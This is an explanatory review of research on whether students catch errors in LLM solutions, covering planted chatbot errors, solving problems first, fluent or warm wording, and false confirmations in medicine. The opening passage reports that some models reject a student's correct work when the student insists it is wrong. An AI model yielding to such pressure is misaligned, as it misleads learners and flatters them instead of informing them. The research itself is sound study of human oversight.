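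If a professor and an answer key disagreed with a student's work, that would be real evidence of a mistake, so some doubt is reasonable. The researchers also did not present the same correct work with a neutral question, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were due to the student's pressure and how many to a general readiness to find fault. But when students asked neutrally whether work containing one planted error was correct, every model identified the error in at least 90% of cases. A student using one of the weaker models therefore has a good chance of learning about a mistake by asking neutrally, but may not get correct work confirmed if they insist it is wrong.

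## How often do students notice that an LLM is wrong?

Besides comparing final answers, students can read the LLM's solution and look for a mistake in it. Researchers have measured how often people catch LLM errors this way, with results from about 15% to more than 90%. None of these studies required students to solve the problem before seeing the LLM's output, though some students probably worked it out anyway.

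### When students have to notice for themselves

The lowest figure comes from learners who were busy studying when the errors appeared. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot and planted factual errors in its answers, each on the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help whenever they wanted, or use an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

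Learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a news release from Tiffany Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors answered 25 to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice results suggest that most missed it. Learners who noticed could have looked up the right answer in the textbook, so their accuracy would probably not have fallen by half. The size of the fall is harder to generalise, because the groups in this quasi-experiment may have differed in other ways and every planted error was directly relevant to the practice problems. In ordinary use, an LLM's errors will often matter less to the next exercise.

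In interviews, some participants said they checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This is a reasonable habit for someone who knows the subject, because most errors will conflict with something they know. It fails for a learner whose belief is mistaken in the same way as the chatbot's answer, as in a false confirmation, and for a beginner who has no belief to compare with the answer. Other participants were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot was more reliable than they were. A later paper by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, also mentions cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains.

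People who check an LLM's answers may not check the ones that are wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or go anywhere else online, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

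Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website on all six questions and 63 never visited one. Only 54 checked some answers but not others. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to check, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether participants visited an outside website. Most seem to have checked or not checked more out of habit than in response to the answer.

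These participants were 46 years old on average, and the questions were obscure. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito. People who know nothing about a subject are unlikely to notice that an answer is wrong, so a student reading a solution in their own course should do better, though the experiment doesn't show how much better.

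### When someone asks them to judge

The highest figure comes from a survey in which Deutsch and Oca asked 38 engineering students at Duke directly whether solutions were correct. The students saw four multiple-choice questions, each with GPT-5.1's choice and a short justification. Two of the four solutions were wrong. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, and they were told not to use AI.

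Only 2 of the 38 students accepted the wrong mechanics solution, and 4 accepted the wrong one on electricity and magnetism. Across both topics, students rejected wrong solutions 92% of the time. But they also rejected correct solutions 21% of the time (4 students in mechanics and 12 in electricity and magnetism). One sentence in the paper's results mistakenly describes students as less accurate on wrong solutions than on correct ones, which contradicts these counts.

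Both wrong solutions were errors that GPT-5.1 made consistently, so asking it again would seldom have exposed them. The students caught them by reading.

The survey's conditions made errors easier to notice. Students rated their confidence in detecting AI hallucinations (confident but incorrect outputs) before they saw any solution, so they knew what to look for. The questions were also short enough to solve in a minute or two, and many students may have rejected a solution because they had worked out a different answer. The survey used only two wrong solutions and volunteers from a single university. The 92% therefore shows what students can do in such conditions, but it would be a poor estimate of what they do during homework.

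Students did much worse on computer code. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) asked 11 first-year computer science students at the University of Barcelona to judge GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on four short programs. They warned the students that the programs might contain errors.

One simple program had a single fault, and all 11 students accepted the feedback that correctly identified it. In another faulty program, GPT-4 Turbo failed to identify the real errors, and 6 of 9 students recognised that the feedback was wrong. A third program was correct, but the feedback described problems that didn't exist, and only 4 of 10 students recognised this. In the remaining program, GPT-4 Turbo found some of the real errors but not all, and 5 of 10 students judged the feedback to be wrong. Some of those 5 may have noticed the errors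 it left out.

Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had changed the code as it suggested and run it, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on how convincing the feedback was. Other students relied on impressions. Some thought a piece of wrong feedback looked "perfect", and some distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code.

In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students with a physics background half an hour to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, with help from ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly. While they worked, students could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and they rated 165 of the 272 replies.

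Two physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's replies to be correct. Students marked 91% of the correct replies as good, but also 57% of the wrong ones. Both percentages must exclude neutral marks, because only 47% of all marks were good, which is lower than either figure. If neutral marks are counted as not accepting the reply, the 57% falls to roughly 40%.

The students in that experiment scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12, and 62% of their final answers came straight from ChatGPT. Another 12 students, who used a search engine, averaged 1.83. That comparison is weak because both groups scored close to zero, and most of the search-engine group took part online while all of the ChatGPT group took part in person. How often students accepted wrong replies is more informative. These students knew more physics than most, but they were short of time and the problems were too hard for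 them, so they had little to check the replies against.

### Catching errors or distrusting everything

The share of LLM errors that students catch means little without the share of correct LLM solutions that the same students reject. A student who rejected every solution would catch every error without showing any ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

| Participants | Task | Wrong output caught | Correct output rejected |
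|---|---|---|---|
| 177 statistics learners | Report errors while studying | 15% | Not given |
| 27 physics students | Mark replies while solving problems | 43% | 9% |
| 11 programming students | Judge feedback on code | 53% | 24% |
| 38 engineering students | Judge short solutions | 92% | 21% |

The engineering students rejected wrong solutions more than four times as often as correct ones, so they were clearly doing more than distrusting everything. The programming students rejected correct feedback at nearly the same rate as the engineering students rejected correct solutions, but they caught far fewer errors.

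How much a student's rejection proves also depends on how often the LLM is right. Let h be the share of wrong solutions that a student rejects, f the share of correct solutions that the student rejects, and m the chance that the LLM is right, as before. Then

P(wrong | rejected) = (1 − m)h / ((1 − m)h + mf)

In the Duke survey, half of the solutions were wrong, and 81% of the solutions that students rejected were wrong. If the same students read 1,000 solutions from an LLM that is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 46 of the 50 wrong solutions, but also about 200 of the 950 correct ones. Only 19% of their rejections would be justified. Still, only about 4 of the 754 solutions they accepted would be wrong, so careful reading would cut the risk that an accepted solution is wrong from 5% to about 0.5%.

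With a strong LLM, a student's suspicion is a good reason to check a solution but not to discard it. The calculation assumes that students would read just as carefully when errors were rare, which they may not. If they caught only 15% of errors, as in the statistics experiment, they would miss about 42 of the 50 wrong solutions.

Some apparent skill at spotting errors is only a general tendency to accept or reject answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots less did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right, so their distrust made no clear difference overall. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the same pattern.

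The results were different for "chatbot literacy", which the researchers measured by asking people how well they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People who scored higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not measurably less accurate when it was right. This looks more like an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the scores are self-ratings, and people who rated themselves highly may have differed in other ways.

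Experience with AI seems to be linked to both better and worse error detection. Among the statistics learners, those who had used chatbots less were also less likely to report errors. At Duke, however, students who used AI more frequently tended to make worse judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36, where 0 means no relationship). So did students who were more confident that they could detect hallucinations (−0.30), but that result could more easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users had higher chatbot literacy and more trust in chatbots. Literacy helped students with wrong answers and trust hindered them, so frequent use could improve or worsen detection, depending on which effect was stronger.

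The Duke correlation also does not isolate missed errors, because Deutsch and Oca calculated it from each student's total number of correct judgements on all four solutions. Of the students' 22 mistakes, 16 were rejections of correct solutions. Heavy users may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more correct ones, or both.

Students can become more suspicious of a tutor even when it makes no errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) found that pupils in Tokyo asked for about 45% more hints after a message warned them that their mathematics tutor could make mistakes, although the tutor made none.

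Students can also be right that something has gone wrong but mistaken about where. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot repeatedly failed to solve a coding problem, and warns that this may convince a learner that the task itself is flawed. Another student copied only part of a correct fix from the chatbot, leaving out the line that mattered. The program still failed, and the student kept telling the chatbot that it had not fixed the error. Both students had good evidence of a problem but could not find its cause without understanding the code.

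### Prior knowledge and the kind of error

Some errors are much easier to see than others. At Georgia Tech, 7 of 30 students found none of the errors in ChatGPT's circuit design, even though they knew it contained some.

An early study at the University of Göttingen, *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023), shows how the difficulty of the question matters. In February 2023, the researchers showed physics students three questions, each with four answers attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers had written one of the four themselves, and it was correct. The three that ChatGPT had written were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The 97 students in the analysis rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers did not ask them to solve the questions first, partly to save time and partly because doing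 so would have influenced their ratings too much.

The easiest question was about rolling motion, and most of the students had seen it with its solution a few weeks earlier. The students rated the correct answer 4.0 on average for scientific accuracy, and ChatGPT's three answers about 2.1. The hardest question asked why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs the water and removes the spoon. Friction with the bottom of the glass slows the water there, which sets up a second, weaker circulation. The water moves inwards along the bottom, carrying the scraps to the middle, then flows up through the centre, outwards near the surface and down the sides.

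One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the movement to a buoyancy effect. According to this answer, a current lifted the scraps, they sank because they were denser than water, and they came to rest in the middle through a natural balancing of currents. The answer did not explain why they would end up in the middle, which was the question. Yet students rated its language as highly as the correct answer's and its accuracy only slightly lower. The difference in accuracy ratings was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the two answers as equally rated.

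Dahlkemper and colleagues also asked students how many marks out of six they would expect for each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, students who expected higher marks saw a bigger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and ChatGPT's. On the question about the paper scraps, expected marks made almost no difference. Few students knew the relevant physics, so their expected marks were probably a poor guide to who could recognise a good explanation.

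Students in this study had the advantage of being able to compare a bad answer with a good one. At home, a student who asks an LLM about the paper scraps and gets only the buoyancy answer would have no better answer to compare it with.

Other studies also suggest that students who know more about the subject are better able to notice errors. In the statistics experiment, errors harmed practice results more for learners who knew less statistics. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of AI in programming education, cites a study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger or better-calibrated beginners could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while the tool could lead struggling students further off course.

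But knowing the subject helps only if the student uses what they know. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found early signs that LLM output helped students with less prior knowledge on multiple-choice exercises, but it may have made students with more prior knowledge do worse on one set of questions. The paper suggests these students may have let the LLM do thinking they could have done themselves.

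Students can also feel familiar with a topic without knowing it. When the chatbot was wrong, Yazan and colleagues' participants were less accurate on questions that felt familiar. Hardly anyone felt very familiar with any of the questions, and the highest average rating was 2.3 out of 7. A vague memory of reading about mosquitoes and human deaths could make the mosquito answer feel right without helping a participant check it. But participants rated their familiarity after answering, so a convincing wrong answer may itself have made the topic feel familiar.

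### Fluent wording

Many researchers blame missed errors on how well LLMs write. Li told Stevens News that people trust chatbots because they sound eloquent and confident, which makes them seem competent. Deutsch and Oca cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants judging ChatGPT's answers to programming questions missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. Because ChatGPT's explanations were clear and professional in tone, participants often preferred them to correct human ones.

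The Göttingen data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its science highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60 on the three questions. Good writing may have made the science more convincing, but students may also have found an explanation clearer because they thought it was correct. When the researchers adjusted for the language ratings, the differences in perceived accuracy shrank, by almost half on the question about waves, but did not disappear, so the students were judging more than the language.

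An experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives better evidence about cause because it changed the chatbot's style and kept the content the same. Participants were randomly assigned to a neutral chatbot or a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, though it had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. The experiment shows that tone alone can affect agreement, but it tested friendliness rather than fluency, so it doesn't measure how many errors students miss because an explanation reads well.

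The layout of an answer can influence children in a similar way. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) describes a guessing game in which many learners judged wrong ChatGPT answers to be correct or were unsure about them. They found a neat, step-by-step format especially convincing when the question was about a procedure. When ChatGPT showed its working on a multiplication problem, some children assumed the answer was right because the working was there. Others read the working, noticed something odd and did the calculation themselves to check the answer.

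### What wrong feedback does to learning

An error that students notice may do them little harm, and a trial with mathematics learners suggests it can even help them. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work through twelve problems on a tutoring platform. One group received accurate LLM feedback, another feedback that was wrong half the time, a third only wrong feedback, and a control group none. All four groups answered the same questions before and after the lesson.

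The learners who received only wrong feedback improved more than those who received none, as did the learners who received accurate feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion than the control group. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems as a result. The summary of the trial is inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. In one place, the group with only wrong feedback rated it most useful, but in another, usefulness fell as errors increased, so it is unclear from the summary whether learners valued feedback that they distrusted.

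In one experiment in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, people who saw LLM explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who saw correct explanations. An explanation with a wrong calculation can still contain a useful method, and a reader who follows the method may learn from it.

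These results seem hard to reconcile with the statistics experiment, in which errors halved practice accuracy. The difference may be due to whether learners noticed the errors. Most of the statistics learners did not report the planted errors, and they then faced practice problems on the point the chatbot had got wrong. The mathematics learners rated wrong feedback as less accurate, so at least some of them knew they could not rely on it. The measures also differ, since the statistics study recorded accuracy during practice while the mathematics study recorded improvement between two tests.

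Feedback that is always wrong is also unusually easy to distrust, because a learner has twelve chances to notice the errors. The group whose feedback was wrong only half the time still did not improve significantly more than the control group. Perhaps the correct feedback led those learners to trust the wrong feedback too, but the trial didn't test this.

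## Does solving the problem first help a student judge the LLM's answer?

A student who solves the problem before reading the LLM's solution can compare the two answers. If they differ, the student may notice an error that a convincing explanation would have hidden.

How many errors the comparison reveals depends on s, the student's chance of being right, and c, the chance of the same wrong answer if both are wrong. When the LLM is wrong, its answer matches the student's only if the student has made the same mistake, so

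P(answers differ | LLM wrong) = 1 − (1 − s)c

The comparison also produces false alarms. When the LLM is right, its answer differs from the student's whenever the student is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − s.

| Student and problem | Wrong LLM answers that differ from the student's | Correct LLM answers that differ from the student's |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, ordinary problem (c = 0.42) | 96% | 10% |
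| Right 60% of the time, ordinary problem (c = 0.42) | 83% | 40% |
| Right 30% of the time, dominant misconception (c = 0.8) | 44% | 70% |

For the student in the last row, a difference is a sign that the LLM is right, because its correct answers differ from the student's more often than its wrong ones do. In general, a difference raises the probability that the LLM is wrong only if s is greater than c / (1 + c), which is about 0.30 for the ordinary problems and 0.44 for those with a dominant misconception.

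Trying the problem first also keeps the student from anchoring on the LLM's answer. A student who has already chosen a diagram, a method and some simplifications can see where the LLM's answer uses different ones.

But the attempt can also become an anchor. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and could revise their own. They revised it in only a minority of cases. They knew the program was right just 68% of the time, so some of their reluctance was reasonable. The same reluctance would help a student in a false conflict but hurt one in a true conflict.

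### Twenty trainee teachers and a charged rod

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, observed what students do with an AI solution after trying the problem themselves. The 20 participants were trainee physics teachers taking an introductory calculus-based electromagnetism course. At the start of the class, before seeing any problem, each student wrote down three features they would check in a classmate's solution. They then spent about 75 minutes on a problem in groups of two or three. Afterwards, each student asked an AI tool to solve it, read the solution once and, before discussing it with anyone, chose one of three responses: accept the solution as valid, lean towards accepting it but check one or two things first, or not accept it.

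The problem concerned a rod of length L with a total charge Q spread evenly along it. The students had to find the electric field at a point a distance d from one end, measured at right angles to the rod. Each small piece of the rod contributes a field with its own strength and direction, so finding the total requires an integral. The part of the field at right angles to the rod is

E = kQ / (d√(L² + d²))

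where k is a physical constant. The students also had to consider two extremes. Very far from the rod, the formula becomes kQ/d², the field of a single point charge. Very close to the end of the rod, it becomes kQ/(Ld), which is half the field of an infinitely long line of charge.

Eight students solved the problem at least in part. The other 12 did not reach a consistent result, mainly because they had trouble setting up and evaluating the integrals. After reading the AI's solution, none of the 20 accepted it outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it after some checks (6 of the 8 and 10 of the 12), and 4 did not accept it (2 from each group).

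The two groups gave different reasons for not accepting the solution. The 8 students who had solved at least part of the problem examined the physics and mathematics, including the signs, the units and whether the procedure fitted the question. Some compared the solution with their own work. The 12 who had not solved it could not follow the mathematics well enough to judge it. One wrote, "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution".

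Suárez and González checked all 20 AI solutions, 17 from GPT-5.4 mini and three from Gemini 3 Flash, and all were correct. The study therefore shows that the students were cautious, but not whether they would have caught an error. One of the 8 did not accept the solution, partly because it used "a vector approach" that differed from the method taught in class. The student was comparing two valid methods, so the doubt was a false alarm of the kind that attempting a problem first can produce.

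The study also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the students' caution came from trying the problem first. They had just written down criteria for judging solutions, and the worksheet asked them directly about validity, which may also have made them cautious. Anyone who has read a long derivation only once might sensibly choose the middle option. Suárez and González point out that students might have accepted a simpler solution more readily. Because the students worked in groups, some of those who had "solved" the problem may have relied on a partner for the hardest step.

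The 12 students who could not follow the integrals could still have checked whether the AI's formula gave the field of a point charge at a great distance, which requires no integration. This check would expose a missing factor of 2 or a wrong power of d, but not every error. For example, the formula kQ/(d(L + d)) gives the expected result when d is very small or very large, but it is wrong for this problem because it gives the field at a point in line with the rod instead of one off to the side. At d = L, its result is about 29% too small.

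### Experiments that change the order

A better way to test solving first is to have some people answer before they see the AI's answer and others answer after. Most experiments of this kind have used physicians or other adults outside education, so their results may not apply directly to students.

Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 adults in Spain for the first of two experiments. Each participant judged three defendants, using seven witness statements per case. A supposed AI system gave an assessment that agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the assessment before giving their own judgement and the other saw it afterwards. When the AI was wrong, the group that saw its assessment first judged the case less accurately than the group that saw it afterwards.

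This supports the idea that an AI's answer can act as an anchor. But the other group gave their judgement before seeing the AI's conclusion, so its mistake could not have affected them yet. The comparison shows that judging first protected their initial judgement, but a student also has to keep a right answer after reading the LLM's wrong one.

The largest of these experiments, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), also tested people after they had seen the AI's suggestion. Each of the 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions. The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and the physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs each layperson saw and about 79% of those the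 physicians saw.

In the "human-first" condition, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. In the "AI-first" condition, they saw the suggestion with the photograph, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden. Some participants in each condition also received an explanation written by an LLM.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. However, the AI was usually right, so following it more closely would help on most photographs and hurt on only a few. To look for this habit, Xu and colleagues counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct final answers only when the AI was also correct. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this could be due to chance. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, it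 was 19 points higher. Xu describes the deference among these physicians as "particularly strong" in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department.

The result for physicians is weaker than it sounds. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to about four people. The measure of deference also depends heavily on how hard the task is. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. The AI was wrong on two or three cases per physician. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still miss all of them about 70 to 80% of the time, and could then be counted as deferential.

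Making a diagnosis first did not stop many laypeople from abandoning it when the LLM's suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy fell from their unaided first decision by 21.1 percentage points when the wrong suggestion came with an LLM explanation, and by 14.6 points when it came without one. Wrong suggestions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. This may reflect their expertise, but at 11.5%, their accuracy had little room to fall.

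*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they follow an AI. In the experiment, 199 adults looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One design made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

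On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation found it only 8% of the time. People using the three designs that encouraged thinking found it 27% of the time. These designs reduced the harm, but people still did much worse than they would have without AI.

The 27% combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Agudo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for deciding first, but it is equally consistent with any pause helping. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own guess while they wait. If so, a student may benefit from thinking about a problem briefly, even without writing out a full solution.

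The experiment closest to a student's situation had the most discouraging result. Nguyen and Do, in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 151 economics students at Hanoi Open University a multiple-choice reading question from an English exam. Every student saw an LLM response that argued for the same wrong option. One group saw a confident version immediately and another saw a hesitant version. Two other groups answered the question first, then saw the confident version and answered again. One of these two groups also received guidance, before its first attempt, on how to read the passage, which pointed towards the right answer.

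| Group | Students | Right before seeing the LLM's answer | Right afterwards | Chose the LLM's wrong option before seeing it | Chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident response immediately | 49 | – | 45% | – | 35% |
| Hesitant response immediately | 30 | – | 30% | – | 40% |
| Answered first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 40% | 64% |
| Answered first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 23% | 53% |

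Working out the right answer first did not stop many students from giving it up. In the two groups that answered first, 29 of the 72 students were right before they saw the LLM's response and only 15 were right afterwards. Their confidence did not change significantly.

Students who answered first ended up less accurate than those who saw the LLM's confident response immediately, but it is less clear that answering first made them more likely to follow the LLM. The group that saw the response immediately was right 45% of the time, while the other two groups were right 40% of the time before seeing any LLM response. A wrong explanation is unlikely to have made students more accurate, so the groups probably differed by chance or from the start. Students joined a group by picking the top option in a shuffled list, and the group sizes were quite uneven. The experiment also used only one question,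 and asking it twice may have suggested to students that their first answer was wrong.

### What happens to learning and confidence

Trying a problem first can help a student learn, even if it doesn't help them catch the next LLM error. In an experiment with about 1,200 people, Kumar and colleagues varied whether participants tried practice maths problems before or after seeing the correct answer, and whether they also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Everyone then took a test without help. The explanations improved test results most for people who had tried the practice problems first, although they also helped those who had read them before trying. Someone who has learned more from one solution should be better prepared to check another, but the experiment tested learning from correct answers, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that an attempt helps students spot wrong ones.

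Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among university students in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They taught 318 students either game theory or Python programming and gave 212 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o. Of these, 63 mostly tried the assignment problems before asking for help and 75 mostly adopted the AI's answers directly. Those who tried first tended to do better in a later exam without AI. The evidence about cause is weaker in this study because the students decided for themselves how to use GPT-4o. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use it actively, so some of the difference in exam scores may reflect what they already knew.

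Students who start with the LLM may also become more confident than their understanding justifies. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson for physics students at Virginia Tech, most of them in their first year. They used an LLM to learn how to solve a problem on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch a listener hears when either the listener or the source is moving. Nobody had taught them the formula. Nearly all solved the problem correctly with the LLM's help, and most then rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10.

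They then had to solve a second problem with their notes but no LLM. In the first problem the listener moved towards the source, and in the second the source moved. Most students got the second one wrong. Many seemed confident and did not recognise the error until someone explained the difference between the two situations.

The two formulas are easy to confuse. If f is the original frequency, u the speed of whatever is moving and v the speed of sound, then the listener hears

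- f(1 + u/v) when moving towards a source that stands still
- f / (1 − u/v) when standing still while the source approaches

A listener moving toward a stationary 500 Hz siren at a tenth of the speed of sound would hear 550 Hz, while a stationary listener would hear about 556 Hz if the siren approached at that speed. A student who used the moving-listener formula for both problems would get a higher pitch each time, as expected, so the wrong answer would look plausible.

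O'Brien and colleagues had no group that tried the first problem without an LLM, and students can also become overconfident after help from a teacher. Still, the lesson shows why confidence is a poor guide for a student who has only solved problems with an LLM. In an anonymous survey before the lesson, 58% of respondents agreed that getting help from an LLM could give them false confidence. Afterwards, 88% agreed, though fewer students took the second survey.

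An older classroom experiment suggests that starting from a flawed answer can also lower the quality of the final one. In Hill's *Taking the help or going alone* (2023), 49 master's students in behavioural economics answered a question about one case from scratch and corrected a supplied answer about another. The supplied answers, 32 written by ChatGPT and 17 by earlier students, all needed some correction. The students scored 28% lower on the correction task, a difference of about 23 marks out of 100, although Hill had told them that ChatGPT had done badly on a similar assignment.

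Many students made small edits to answers that needed large ones. Hill suggests that this may be confirmation bias, a tendency not to look hard enough for evidence against a position one already holds. It made no significant difference whether ChatGPT or a student had written the supplied answer, so the problem may have more to do with correcting someone else's work than with AI. Every student did the correction task second, which could have affected the scores, although they had a week to finish the assignment. They also corrected an answer to a different case from the one they had solved, so the experiment did not test whether solving a case first helps a student correct an answer to it.

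### Which students benefit

Solving first is most useful to students whose attempt is at least partly right. They don't need to finish the problem. In the charged-rod problem, a student who draws the rod to the right of the point can see that a positive charge on it must produce a field pointing left. They can then check the sign of that part of the LLM's answer, even if they can't do the integral. If their work agrees with the LLM's up to a certain line, they also know where to start looking for the error.

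Some evidence from other adults suggests that people who do better alone are harder to mislead. In the skin experiment, deferential laypeople had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions, compared with 72.5% for the others. This comparison is partly circular, because people who are better at diagnosis are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, and so avoid the "deferential" label. In the experiment with meals, the designs that encouraged thinking helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed mental effort. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong.

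A student whose attempt is wrong can still benefit if the LLM has made a different mistake, because the disagreement gives the student a reason to recheck both answers. When both are wrong, their answers differ 58% of the time if c is 0.42, but only 20% of the time if c is 0.8.

Students who cannot get far with the problem gain less from trying it first. The 12 trainee teachers who could not follow the integrals did at least find out which part of the physics or mathematics they needed to learn. That gives a student a more precise question to ask, although Suárez and González warn that asking the AI to explain a step is not the same as understanding it. They recommend teaching students to check solutions as part of solving problems, which would give students like these practice in finding what they do not understand.

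In a false confirmation, the student and the LLM give the same wrong answer, so solving the problem first doesn't alert the student to the LLM's error. In the two Hanoi groups that answered first, 24 of the 72 students had chosen the wrong option before seeing the LLM's argument for it.

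## What happens when the LLM agrees with a wrong answer?

No controlled classroom experiment seems to have tested what students do when an LLM repeats their wrong answer. The Hanoi experiment created this situation by accident for 24 students, but its before-and-after totals do not show how many kept the wrong option. The closest experiments involve physicians and pathologists who used specialised prediction software instead of an LLM, so they apply to students only by analogy.

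In the survey that O'Brien and colleagues gave before their physics lesson, 77% of respondents agreed that LLMs could help by checking their work. But when the researchers compared each student's answers to two similar statements, 67% agreed more strongly that an LLM's help could leave them with false confidence than that an instructor's could, while 15% agreed more strongly with the statement about instructors.

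### The rule of disagreement

A student who compares their homework answers with an LLM's may recheck only the ones that differ. In medicine, Kempt and Nagel defended a similar "rule of disagreement" for AI second opinions, under which a physician consults another physician only if the AI's diagnosis differs substantially from their own. Jongsma and Sand objected that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because the physician and the AI can both be wrong.

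In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rosenbacke and three colleagues argue that this dispute depends on how often false confirmations occur. Jussupow and colleagues had already described the situation as a worst case, because the person making the decision does not detect the problem. Rosenbacke named it and tried to count how often it happens.

Rosenbacke's main evidence comes from an experiment with 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals. Each physician judged whether each of ten young children would have recurrent middle ear infections, using only a list of seven risk factors, such as earlier infections, breastfeeding and smoking parents. The physicians first ranked the risk factors by importance, which he hoped would make them think carefully. They then gave a yes-or-no diagnosis for each child, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation of how the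 AI weighed the risk factors and could change their answer again.

The AI was right about six of the ten children, but the physicians did not know this. Rosenbacke told them to assume that the algorithm had passed validation and met national guidelines.

The table shows how many of the 11 physicians were wrong about each of the four children that the AI misjudged.

| Child | Wrong before seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after its answer | Wrong after its explanation |
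|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 30 | 33 |

The first column gives the 24 false confirmations. No physician corrected any of them after seeing the AI's answer, and one physician corrected one after seeing the explanation. The same physician also changed a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, so there was no net gain in correct diagnoses. Another physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning", apparently treating the AI's agreement as proof.

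Child 5 accounts for nine of the 24. This child had six siblings and a parent who smoked, and had not been breastfed or vaccinated against pneumococcal infection. Nine physicians and the AI predicted recurrent infections, but the child did not develop them. The case is a good example of a shared error because the AI also had access to the risk factors that misled the physicians.

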